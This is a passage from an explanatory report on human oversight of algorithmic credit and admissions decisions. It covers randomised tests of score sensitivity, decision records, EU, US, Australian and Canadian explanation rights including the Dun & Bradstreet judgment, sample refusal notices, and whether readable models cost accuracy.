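where Y is 1 if the university admits the applicant and 0 if it does not, H is the higher of the applicant's two scores, L is the lower, and E is the average over applicants. If officers admitted 40% of applicants when they saw the higher score and 30% when they saw the lower one, AS would be 0.10.

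The experiment covered 19,545 applications to a highly selective US university in the 2022 admissions cycle. The researchers trained two models to predict admission, one on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate overall, and each turned its prediction into a score from 1 to 10. The two scores differed for 14,305 applicants (73.2%). For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw, and did not tell them which model it came from. Because neither model was clearly better, the random choice avoided the ethical problem of deliberately showing officers a worse score for some applicants.

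Among the applicants whose two scores differed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Larger gaps between the scores did not consistently produce larger effects. Lee, Alvero and colleagues found little evidence of algorithmic sensitivity in this setting.

The researchers give two possible explanations for the result. Officers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have relied on it while treating small differences as unimportant. The experiment does not show which is right, because every officer saw a score for every application. Admission rates rose steadily with the score shown, which the researchers take as evidence that the scores mattered. But both models were trained on the university's past decisions, so the same pattern would appear even if officers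 had ignored the scores.

The data also can't rule out an effect that would matter a great deal to an applicant. They exclude only effects larger than about one percentage point. The university admitted only about 4% of the applicants whose lower score was displayed, so a one-point rise would improve their chances by roughly a quarter.

The researchers add that other kinds of disagreement between models might have different effects, and that disagreements were concentrated among applicants with middling scores. For a bank, the setting matters most. The university's officers were experienced and read essays and recommendation letters, and the university used the score as a rough guide to where they should direct their attention, never as a threshold. If a bank refuses applicants who score below 60, moving from 58 to 62 changes the recommendation by itself. The finding therefore gives a bank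 no reason to assume that its own officers are equally unaffected, but the bank can easily use the same design to find out. When the supplier releases a new version of comparable accuracy, the bank can run both versions for a few months and randomise which score officers see.

### Who must see what, and when

Knowing who is responsible and how the output is used makes it possible to specify what each person must see. In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Microsoft (2020) argued that the first question to settle is who a system should be intelligible to and for what purpose. It also asked the institute to clarify whether "user" meant the person making a decision with AI or the person affected by the decision.

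The engineering association IEEE takes a similar approach in its standard IEEE 7001-2021 (IEEE, 2022), which covers software such as recommender systems as well as robots and vehicles. *IEEE P7001* (2021), a paper on the draft by members of the working group, lists five groups of stakeholders: users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group, the draft sets levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 (the maximum achievable). The final standard has five levels for each group, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

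| Person | When | What they must see | Purpose | Closest IEEE 7001 group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Before the decision takes effect | The output, its main reasons and its uncertainty; what it leaves out; the deadline and the default | To accept, correct or stop the output | Users |
| Affected person | Before the system processes their data | That the deployer uses the system, and what data feeds it | To correct the data or ask questions | Wider public and bystanders |
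| Affected person | With the decision, and for as long as they can challenge it | The data used, the main reasons, what the human did, and who can reverse the result | To challenge the decision | None; lawyers if the case goes to court |
| Auditor | Before the system goes live, and regularly afterwards | Test results, error rates by group, override patterns and any randomised comparison | To judge whether the deployer should use the system | Safety certifiers |
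| Auditor | After a complaint or an incident | The full decision record | To reconstruct what happened | Accident investigators; lawyers and expert witnesses |
| Developer | During testing, and throughout use | The inputs the model received, overrides with their reasons, and later outcomes, without names where possible | To find and fix faults | None |

The standard has no specific group for people who are affected by a system but do not use it. The person who uses a care robot is also the person it affects, but a loan officer uses a credit score and the applicant bears the result. The closest group for the applicant is the wider public. The draft's requirements for that group, which include the system identifying itself and warning about the data it collects, would not tell an applicant why the bank refused the loan. Developers also have no group because the standard treats them as the people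 who apply it, although they cannot fix errors that the bank never reports to them.

The levels are more useful for writing a contract. In the draft's examples for robots, level 1 for users is a manual and level 2 is an interactive visualisation. At level 3 the system answers "why" questions, and at level 4 it also answers "what if" questions. For accident investigators, level 1 is a recording device and level 4 requires a log of the reasons for high-level decisions. A loan officer who must explain refusals needs something like level 3 for users, and an auditor who must reconstruct them needs something like level 4 for investigators.

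A contract should state the level for each group. Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a supplier could comply by giving officers a manual and applicants nothing. According to the paper, a bare claim of compliance would be misleading. The levels also measure only whether a feature exists, so a separate test is needed to show whether people can use it.

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a similar division of information for automated government decisions: a clear path to review for the people affected, a plain-language explanation of the process on departmental websites, and access to business rules and algorithms for independent experts. Services Australia, which now runs these payments, says the government has accepted all of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle.

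### What a decision record contains

Most of the table depends on the deployer having kept the right information about each case. For the loan example, the record needs these fields:

- a case number, and the name or job title of whoever answers for the decision
- the inputs the bank sent and the inputs the model received, with the source and date of each
- the model version, the threshold and any other settings in force at the time
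- the score, its uncertainty and the main reasons the supplier gave for it
- exactly what the officer's screen showed, including whether it hid the score
- when the output arrived, who opened the file and when
- the default action and its deadline
- what the officer did, with "approved", "overrode" and "took no action" as separate entries
- the officer's reasons, and any evidence used besides the score
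- the final decision, and when it took effect
- what the bank told the applicant, and when
- any challenge, who reviewed it, the result and whether the correction took effect
- what happened later, such as whether the applicant repaid the loan

An AI agent that takes many steps to reach a decision needs a longer log than a credit score does. For a credit score, software can fill in most of the fields automatically, and the loan officer's reasons are the main exception. The bank should ask for reasons when the officer agrees with the score as well as when the officer overrides it, at least for a random sample. If only overrides require a written reason, officers can clear their queue fastest by agreeing with the score. Officers should write their reasons before the decision takes effect, because reasons written after a complaint are likely to be a defence of the refusal.

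## What the law entitles people to be told

A full decision record contains far more than the bank would normally send an applicant, and the law seldom requires the bank to send all of it. To work out what it must send, the bank has to check whether a duty applies to the decision, who owes the information to whom, what the information must contain and what the bank may withhold. This section describes the rules in force or already scheduled as of early December 2026.

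### When European law requires an explanation

If the bank in the loan example lends in the EU, three laws could entitle the applicant to an explanation. Which of them apply depends partly on what the loan officer did.

The GDPR gives the narrowest right. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask a *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. It refers to the solely automated decisions covered by Article 22, which since the SCHUFA ruling can include producing a score. If the officer really makes the decision, the right may not apply, although the words "at least in those cases" in Article 15 leave some room to argue that it does. Even if it doesn't, the applicant can ask for a copy of their personal data.

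Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive is broader. It applies whenever a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and request a review. The rules apply from 20 November 2026 through national laws, so an applicant has to rely on their own country's wording. The directive does not cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000.

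Under the third law, the AI Act, a person can demand an explanation from a deployer that makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, which reproduces the amended text. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not include the word "solely", so a decision by a loan officer who relied on a system's credit score can qualify.

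Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Radtke's *Right to explanation* finds no significant difference in scope between Article 86 and the GDPR, and concludes that Article 86 adds little beyond an explanation of the system's role in the decision. This underestimates Article 86, which could still entitle an applicant to an explanation where the GDPR right does not apply. The Credit Directive now provides much of the same protection for consumer loans, but rejected job applicants have no equivalent.

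What the GDPR entitles people to be told may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that a European Commission proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. A company could then treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made it. The proposal would also let controllers refuse, delay or charge for some access requests. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among the member states dropped the change to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October. The Council now negotiates with the other EU institutions on the basis of that position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing Article 22 still applies.

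### When the AI Act's duties begin

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk because they form part of regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 14, on transparency to deployers and human oversight. Article 86, on the right to an explanation, is in Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendment changes only the dates of duties it specifically addresses. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the date for the right to an explanation, so the right already formally applies.

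Article 86 may have almost nothing to apply to yet, because Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in the postponed part of the Act. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market when the Chapter III rules start, including every credit score now in use, unless the system's design changes significantly from that date. A private lender could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 before December 2027, and none afterwards if the supplier doesn't significantly change the score's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

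A court could reject this reading because it would leave in force a right that hardly anyone could use. A bank buying a score can avoid the uncertainty by agreeing with the supplier in their contract that the bank will give explanations to the Article 86 standard from the first day of use, and that the supplier will provide what the bank needs to do so.

### From the supplier to the applicant

Articles 13 and 14 place duties on the supplier and give the applicant nothing directly. Article 13 requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include the system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations. Under Article 14, the supplier must also enable the people assigned to oversee the system to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output.

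Article 26 requires the deployer to tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Article 86 lets an affected person ask about a particular decision. These rules rely on information passing from the supplier to the bank and from the bank to the applicant.

This chain is weak at the start because Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A supplier could therefore supply a compliant manual and a system that gives scores without reasons, unless the bank's contract requires reasons.

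Under the GDPR, the supplier may owe the applicant an explanation directly, as in the SCHUFA case, while the bank remains a controller for its own use of the applicant's data. The bank's letter should name both, since an applicant can't be expected to know which of them has the explanation.

### The dispute over the GDPR right

For years it was unclear whether the GDPR gave anyone a right to an explanation of an individual decision. Recital 71 says that people should have one, but recitals guide interpretation and do not create rights by themselves. Article 22(3), which is binding, lists only the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. An AlgoSoc commentary published before the EU adopted the AI Act contrasted this ambiguity with the explicit wording of what became Article 86 of the Act.

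Sceptics also argued from the structure of the law. The phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" appears in Articles 13, 14 and 15. Articles 13 and 14 concern information that the controller must provide without being asked, usually before it has made any decision and so before there is an individual result to explain. If the phrase means the same thing in all three articles, a general description of the system is enough under Article 15 too.

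Radtke sets out this argument and rejects it. An access request would be of little use if it produced only the general description already available, and the controller can more easily be specific after the decision. The CJEU had also ruled, in an earlier case about who receives personal data, that Article 15 gives people a genuine right of access, unlike Articles 13 and 14. A credit-scoring case that began with a phone contract settled the question.

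### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved in the assessment. The company challenged the order, claiming that a trade secret allowed it to say nothing more.

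In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken the GDPR because its explanation did not let CK understand how it had reached her score. The agency had told her that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". The ruling became final, but the agency provided nothing further. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had already done enough.

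CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit standing, while according to the profile behind the refusal she could not pay €10 a month. This suggested that the agency had explained a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

The court appointed an expert to specify what the agency had to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, adds that the expert wanted at least 25 comparable profiles, not anonymised, so that CK could check the explanation against other people's results. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all this.

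In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced. The court reasoned mainly from the purpose of the right. People can contest a decision under Article 22(3) only if they understand the reasons for it, so the information they receive must enable them to understand those reasons.

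The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result. The agency therefore has to explain any difference between the method it actually used for CK's real profile and the one it described to her. The explanation must also be concise, intelligible and easy to access.

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Complexity does not excuse the controller from explaining. The judgment requires a description that lets the person understand which of their data the controller used. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release isn't binding, but the duty to explain the procedure and principles already implies that the controller must explain how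 it used the data.

Under the judgment, the Vienna court could also find that, for profiling like CK's, it is enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is called a *counterfactual explanation*. The judgment presents it as one possibility, so a controller can't assume that a counterfactual will always be enough, or that every explanation needs one.

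The opening words of Article 15(1) also give people access to their personal data so that they can verify it, whether or not they want the logic explained. The Court of Justice of the EU indicated that CK could use this right to obtain the credit profile itself. An applicant who suspects that the bank recorded the wrong income should therefore ask for both the data and the explanation.

### What a company may keep secret

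Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known or easily accessible to people in the field, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can meet all three conditions. In CK's case, the Vienna court noted that Austria's Supreme Court treats profiling algorithms as trade secrets.

The CJEU accepted that the right to an explanation has limits. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the 25 comparable profiles. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out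 such a provision because the interests must be balanced case by case.

In the loan example, the supplier might object to revealing the exact weight its model gives to income. The bank can still tell the applicant which data the model used, whether a higher income raises the score and what would have changed the result. If the applicant needs the exact weight to contest the refusal, the authority or court can examine it in confidence and decide how much of it, if any, to disclose. The bank is unlikely to meet the court's standard if it withholds the whole explanation because one number is secret.

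The judgment does not specify whether the controller must submit the information every time it withholds something or only once the person complains. Sending every disputed formula to an authority would be slow and expensive, so banks will probably wait for complaints. They should at least tell applicants that they have withheld something and where to challenge it.

### Two notices for the refused loan

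A draft notice is the easiest way to see how an accurate explanation can still be inadequate. Suppose the supplier's model uses only income and account balance, and the bank normally refuses applicants who score below 60. All figures are illustrative. The following notice would probably fail.

> We have refused your loan application. Your credit score was 52, and our threshold is 60. Our supplier calculates the score as S = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 0.04I − 0.27B)), where I is your annual income and B is your account balance, both in thousands of dollars.

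Everything in it is true, and an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000 do give a score of 52 under the formula. An applicant who is good at algebra could work out what would have produced a 60, but most could not, and the CJEU does not expect them to. A letter saying only that the applicant "did not meet our lending criteria" would fail for the opposite reason, because it explains nothing about the procedure.

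A notice that would probably satisfy the court's wording uses the same model.

> We refused your loan application mainly because of a credit score. Our supplier, whose name and address are below, gave you 52 out of 100, and we normally refuse applications that score below 60. A loan officer read your file and found no reason to make an exception. The supplier used two pieces of information about you: your annual income of $50,000, which you gave us, and your account balance of $4,000, which we took from our records on the day you applied. Its model estimates how likely people are to repay, based on what happened with earlier loans. A higher income or balance raises the score. With the same income and a balance of $5,300, or the same balance and an income of $59,000, you would have scored just over 60, and we would normally have approved the loan. If any of this information is wrong, or if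 we should know something else about your circumstances, you can call the number below. A person who took no part in this decision will review it and can reverse it.

The second paragraph covers the data and how the model used it, and the third follows the court's suggestion about changes in the data. The last paragraph puts the applicant's rights under Article 22(3) into practice, though Article 15(1)(h) does not require it. The notice does not give the formula, which should ease the supplier's concern about its trade secret.

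Under the GDPR the applicant has to ask for this explanation, and the bank normally has one month to reply. Sending it with the refusal is better, because people who don't know that a score was involved are unlikely to ask about it. The consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) recommends that official guidelines on Article 86 encourage deployers to do this. It also proposes requiring deployers who refuse to explain to give reasons within a short, fixed time.

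BEUC argues that an explanation should help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight. That would make the right to complain to an authority more useful. But Article 86 requires an explanation of only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and bias is hard to detect from an explanation sent to a single applicant.

### Whether the judgment helps applicants

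Radtke considers the debate over whether the right exists closed for now. Metikoš, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, is much less satisfied. He called the judgment a "pyrrhic victory" in a blog post, and in a later column, *A Procedural Sedative* (2025), he argues that explanations may calm people down without giving them what they need to contest a decision.

Metikoš objects mainly that the company chooses the explanation, and he concludes that people have a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. By his reading, the court excluded technical information such as the formula, so outsiders cannot check what the company says. A company that has done something wrong also has an incentive to choose a reassuring explanation. The methods for explaining complex models make this worse, because they can produce several contradictory explanations of the same model.

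The conclusion overstates the law. Controllers must explain the procedure "actually applied", so a false explanation breaches their duty. The court held that disclosing a formula alone is not enough, but it did not forbid disclosing it. It also required controllers to submit disputed secrets to an authority or court. Radtke therefore expects national courts to consider limited disclosure of the algorithm where someone needs it to assess the explanation.

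The criticism is much stronger as a statement about what applicants can prove. The applicant who receives the good notice cannot tell whether a balance of $5,300 would have been enough. The Vienna court's expert wanted to solve this problem with the formula and the comparable profiles, but the CJEU did not adopt that list as a general minimum. A supplier could describe a simple model while running a different one, and only someone with access to the system would find out.

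Metikoš also predicts delay, because the authorities that must weigh trade secrets are already overloaded. CK's case supports his prediction. She won a final court ruling in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it in February 2025.

He would like courts to read Article 86 more ambitiously, as a duty to use models that people can understand directly. The text does not clearly support this, since it mentions explanations but not model types. A buyer does not have to wait for a court to decide, because the contract can let an independent auditor enter the changed balance into the same version of the model and see whether the score passes 60. The auditor could then check the notice without the formula being published.

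### Rules outside the EU

American credit law entitles people who are refused credit to learn why, whether or not a machine was involved. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It cannot just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score.

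A notice can still give little detail. The official commentary on Regulation B states that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short. The applicant in the loan example might learn only that the reasons were income and account balance, which is much less than the EU notice tells them.

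The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons. A regulator can withdraw a circular more easily than a regulation, so a contract should cite Regulation B itself.

When a lender relies on a credit agency's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to identify the agency and tell the applicant that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. That statement is almost the reverse of the SCHUFA ruling, so an international bank can't safely use it in its European letters.

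California's rules on automated decision-making technology require businesses already using it for significant decisions to comply by 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses must give notice before using it and, on request, explain its purpose, its logic and the outcome for the person. A decision reviewed by a human falls outside the rules only if the reviewer can interpret the output, considers it with other relevant information and has authority to change the result. This test is clearer than the EU's "solely". The state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law, so the rules will matter more to rejected job applicants than to most refused borrowers. Colorado's SB 26-189 also takes effect on 1 January 2027.

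From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use in decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or interests. They must also state which kinds of decisions the programs make alone and which they contribute to substantially and directly. This disclosure is general. Someone refused a loan would learn from the policy that the bank uses a score, but the duty does not entitle them to an explanation of their own refusal.

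Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments but not private banks. It covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Departments must give notice that they use automation and provide a meaningful explanation of how and why they reached a decision. The explanation must be more detailed when the system's potential impact is greater. Departments must also tell people how to challenge the result.

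| Rule | What triggers the duty | Who informs whom | What the information must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing, including a score a lender draws strongly on | Controller to the affected person, on request | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data; the significance and likely consequences |
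| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8), from 20 November 2026 | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing | Lender to the consumer, on request | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, from 2 December 2027 for Annex III | The supply of a high-risk system | Supplier to the deployer and its overseers | Purpose, accuracy and limits; how to interpret and oversee the system |
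| AI Act, Article 86, formally from 2 August 2026 | A significant decision based on the output of most Annex III systems | Deployer to the affected person, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US Regulation B | A refusal of credit, with or without AI | Lender to the applicant | The specific principal reasons, or how to get them |
| California's automated decision rules, from 1 January 2027 for existing uses | A significant decision in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | Business to the consumer, before use and on request | Purpose, logic and outcome |
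| Australia's Privacy Act, from 10 December 2026 | Use of personal information by a program that makes or substantially contributes to a significant decision | Organisation to the public, in its privacy policy | The kinds of information used and the kinds of decisions affected |
| Canada's directive | An administrative decision that a federal system makes or supports | Department to the affected person | How and why the department decided, and how to challenge it |

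No rule is the strictest on every point, so a company that works in several countries cannot follow just one. Regulation B entitles applicants to reasons even when a person made the whole decision, which the GDPR's right to an explanation does not cover. The GDPR requires a fuller account, but the applicant has to ask for it. A single company policy would need to provide an explanation whenever Regulation B requires one, include the detail the GDPR requires, and add the statements that each country requires.

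## Choosing between a glass box and a black box

None of these rules clearly requires a lender to use a model that people can read, but the choice of model affects how easily the lender can comply. The lender can take the reasons for a refusal straight from a readable model's calculation, but has to use a separate method to estimate them if the model is unreadable. The main argument for unreadable models is that they are more accurate, and inaccurate models harm applicants too.

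The term *glass box* can mean either a readable model or a set of visible checks around a closed model. If the bank's contract doesn't say which, a supplier could deliver only the checks and claim to have met the clause, even though the bank wanted a readable model.

### Models that people can read

A *scorecard* assigns points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. A short *decision tree* is a series of questions, such as whether income is at least $40,000 and then whether the balance is at least $5,000. The applicant in the loan example would meet the income threshold but not the balance threshold.

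A *generalised additive model* works like a scorecard, but uses a curve for each input instead of a fixed number of points per dollar:

output = constant + f₁(input₁) + f₂(input₂) + … + fₙ(inputₙ)

Each *f* is a function of one input, so anyone can chart it and read off how much a given income adds. No input changes what another contributes, so an income of $50,000 adds the same amount whatever the balance. A reader can therefore study one chart at a time and add up the results. If the model estimates a probability, a fixed formula usually converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. A higher total always gives a higher probability, so the charts still show whether an input raises or lowers the result.

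An *Explainable Boosting Machine* (EBM) is an additive model that learns its curves from data in many small steps. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes InterpretML, a free software package for building EBMs. An EBM can also include charts for selected pairs of inputs, such as income and age. These charts can make the model more accurate but harder to read, because the effect of a higher income then depends on the applicant's age.

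Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, classify decision trees as models a person can work through from start to finish, and EBMs as models a person can understand part by part. This difference matters to an applicant because most people could answer five questions in a tree without help, but many would need the bank to find their place on thirty charts.

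### The loan example as a scorecard

Suppose the supplier used this invented scorecard instead of the formula in the earlier notice. All figures are illustrative.

score = income in thousands of dollars + 2 × balance in thousands of dollars

The bank approves applicants who score at least 78. An applicant with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000 scores 50 + 8 = 58, so the bank refuses the loan.

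Anyone with the scorecard can easily check this refusal and work out what would reverse it, and the applicant, the officer and the auditor will all get the same answers. If the bank had recorded the income as $5,000, the score would be 13, and the applicant would see a 5 where there should be a 50. With the correct income, the applicant is 20 points short, so either an income of $70,000 or a balance of $14,000 would be enough, as would an income of $60,000 with a balance of $9,000.

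An applicant who sees the scorecard can ask why a dollar in the account should count twice as much as a dollar of income, or why the threshold is 78. The scorecard doesn't include the reasons, but somebody at the bank should be able to give them.

When the points follow a curve, the advice can change. Suppose the points for the balance stop rising at $10,000. An applicant with an income of $50,000 can then score at most 50 + 20 = 70, and no amount of saving will reverse the refusal. A letter that mentioned only "2 points for each $1,000" would encourage the applicant to save more anyway. The applicant needs to see the curve, or at least the part that covers realistic changes.

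Readable rules are also easier to game. An applicant could borrow $10,000 from a relative on the day of the application and return it the next morning. The bank can use the average balance over six months instead. The problem is harder in fraud detection. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023) quotes a developer who did not want to explain fraud-prevention decisions because the explanations would also reveal to fraudsters how the detection works. Such an organisation can still use a readable model and show its rules only to staff and auditors.

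### Visible checks around a closed model

*Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) uses "glass box" in its other sense, to mean checks on what goes into a system and what comes out. Its method has four main steps.

1. The organisation names a value, such as fairness, and specifies whose point of view it is taking.
2. It agrees on a norm that counts as respecting that value in this particular setting.
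3. It turns the norm into a requirement about the system's inputs or outputs.
4. It checks whether the system meets the requirement, by formal proof, simulation or monitoring.

Aler Tubella and colleagues call the first three steps the interpretation stage and the last the observation stage. They illustrate the method with a bank that decides on mortgages. One norm for fairness between bank and customer is that the bank should grant a mortgage if the monthly payments are below 30% of the customer's expected income. For fairness between customers, people in the same five-year age bracket whose incomes differ by no more than $100 a month should get the same decision on loans that differ by no more than $5,000. For privacy, the bank might enter only information that customers already give the tax agency. The researchers want the bank to state its norms openly so that people can dispute them,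 and they do not claim that these examples are the best norms.

If the bank in the loan example adopted the 30% norm, the limit for someone earning $50,000 a year, or about $4,167 a month, would be $1,250 a month. Refusing a loan with monthly payments of $1,000 would break the norm, and the bank could detect this without opening the supplier's model, which is an advantage when the bank buys a secret score.

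The check cannot show why the model refused the applicant. If the payments were $1,300, the norm would permit a refusal for any reason, including a bad one such as the applicant's postcode. Monitoring finds only the kinds of wrong decision that someone defined in advance.

Some norms are also hard to check or to set. The bank can test the 30% norm on a single file, but it needs data on many applicants to check whether it treats similar people alike. Limits can be too tight or too loose. The researchers give the example of capping mortgage interest at 1.5 times the central bank's rate, which becomes very hard to maintain when that rate falls to zero. A cap of that rate plus 2 might be too loose to guarantee much fairness.

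### A readable layer between a language model and the decision

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes a design for decisions that depend on documents. A language model extracts facts from the documents, and a *Bayesian network* uses those facts to work out the result. A Bayesian network is a diagram of named facts, with arrows showing which facts affect the probability of others. Experts and legal authorities specify the diagram before anyone uses the system.

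Leonelli illustrates the design with an invented application for a benefit. The network has four conditions: employment status, income, residency and contribution record. The language model finds strong evidence that the applicant is unemployed, but also weak evidence of a regular income. The network flags the conflict, and the system runs the language model again on the evidence about income, such as bank statements. This time, the language model classifies the applicant as having no income. The network then gives a 0.87 probability of eligibility and a probability for each condition. An applicant who disagrees can challenge a single condition, such as the contribution record.

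The network treats what the language model extracts as evidence, not as fact. Suppose 10% of unemployed applicants have a regular income, or odds of 1 to 9. If the language model is three times as likely to report a regular income when there is one as when there is not, its report raises the odds to 3 to 9 and the probability to 25%. If the network treated the report as fact, the probability would be 100%.

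The proposal is still a research agenda. Nobody yet has a sound way to convert a language model's confidence into the probabilities that the network needs. The language model also remains a black box. If it regularly misses a certain way of describing casual work, the network's calculations will be correct but based on wrong facts, and inspecting the diagram will not reveal the error.

Leonelli warns about who controls the network. Somebody has to decide which conditions count, settle disagreements between experts and authorise changes when the law changes. If they get the diagram wrong, it will produce records that are "internally coherent but normatively wrong". Officials may trust those records more than they would a language model alone, because the records look orderly and can be audited. An agency adopting this design would therefore need to name a person responsible for the diagram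 and let applicants challenge it as well as the facts entered into it.

### Whether readability costs accuracy

In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. A separate explanation only approximates a black box and may misstate how it reached a result, whereas people can see how a readable model works from the model itself. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky retell one of Rudin's examples, in which a very simple model predicts about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system used in the US justice system. They accept that readable models are sometimes less accurate, but think this happens less often than people assume.

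An older medical case shows why accuracy figures are not enough. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues published an additive model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. In the model, asthma lowered the risk. This pattern was real in the data because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld that care from patients with asthma. Doctors could see the problem in the model and correct it. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed it, since the test patients had received the same care and showed the same pattern.

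Recent comparisons on tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, give mixed results. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) tests how well ten models identify people in a US health survey who have ever had a heart attack. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tests 33 methods of predicting loan defaults. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ranks 99 entries on datasets from many fields.

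| Comparison | Measure | Readable models | Black-box models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues: heart attacks, 442,067 people | AUC | EBM 0.8430; logistic regression 0.8405 | XGBoost 0.8430; best model 0.8440 |
| Baesens and colleagues: side experiment on six large loan datasets, with defaults reduced to 15% | AUC | Logistic regression 0.716 | CatBoost 0.770; TabPFN-3 0.783 |
| Cheng and colleagues: 51 datasets | Elo | EBM 1,254; linear model 988 | CatBoost 1,400; best model 1,957 |

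*Logistic regression* is a weighted sum converted into a probability, so it is close to a scorecard. XGBoost and CatBoost combine many decision trees. TabPFN-3 is a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables, and it can make predictions for a new dataset without further training.

AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random person who defaults than to a random person who repays. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Elo is a rating system based on head-to-head wins. If one model's rating is *d* points above another's, its expected share of wins is

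1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

*TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. By the same formula, CatBoost's 146-point lead over the EBM means it wins about 70% of the time, and the best model's 703-point lead means it wins about 98% of the time.

On the heart-attack data, readable models predicted almost as well as less readable ones. The choice of inputs mattered much more than the choice of model. When the researchers removed two inputs that usually follow a heart diagnosis, such as a chest scan, every model's AUC fell by about 0.05, roughly eleven times the gap between the best and worst remaining models.

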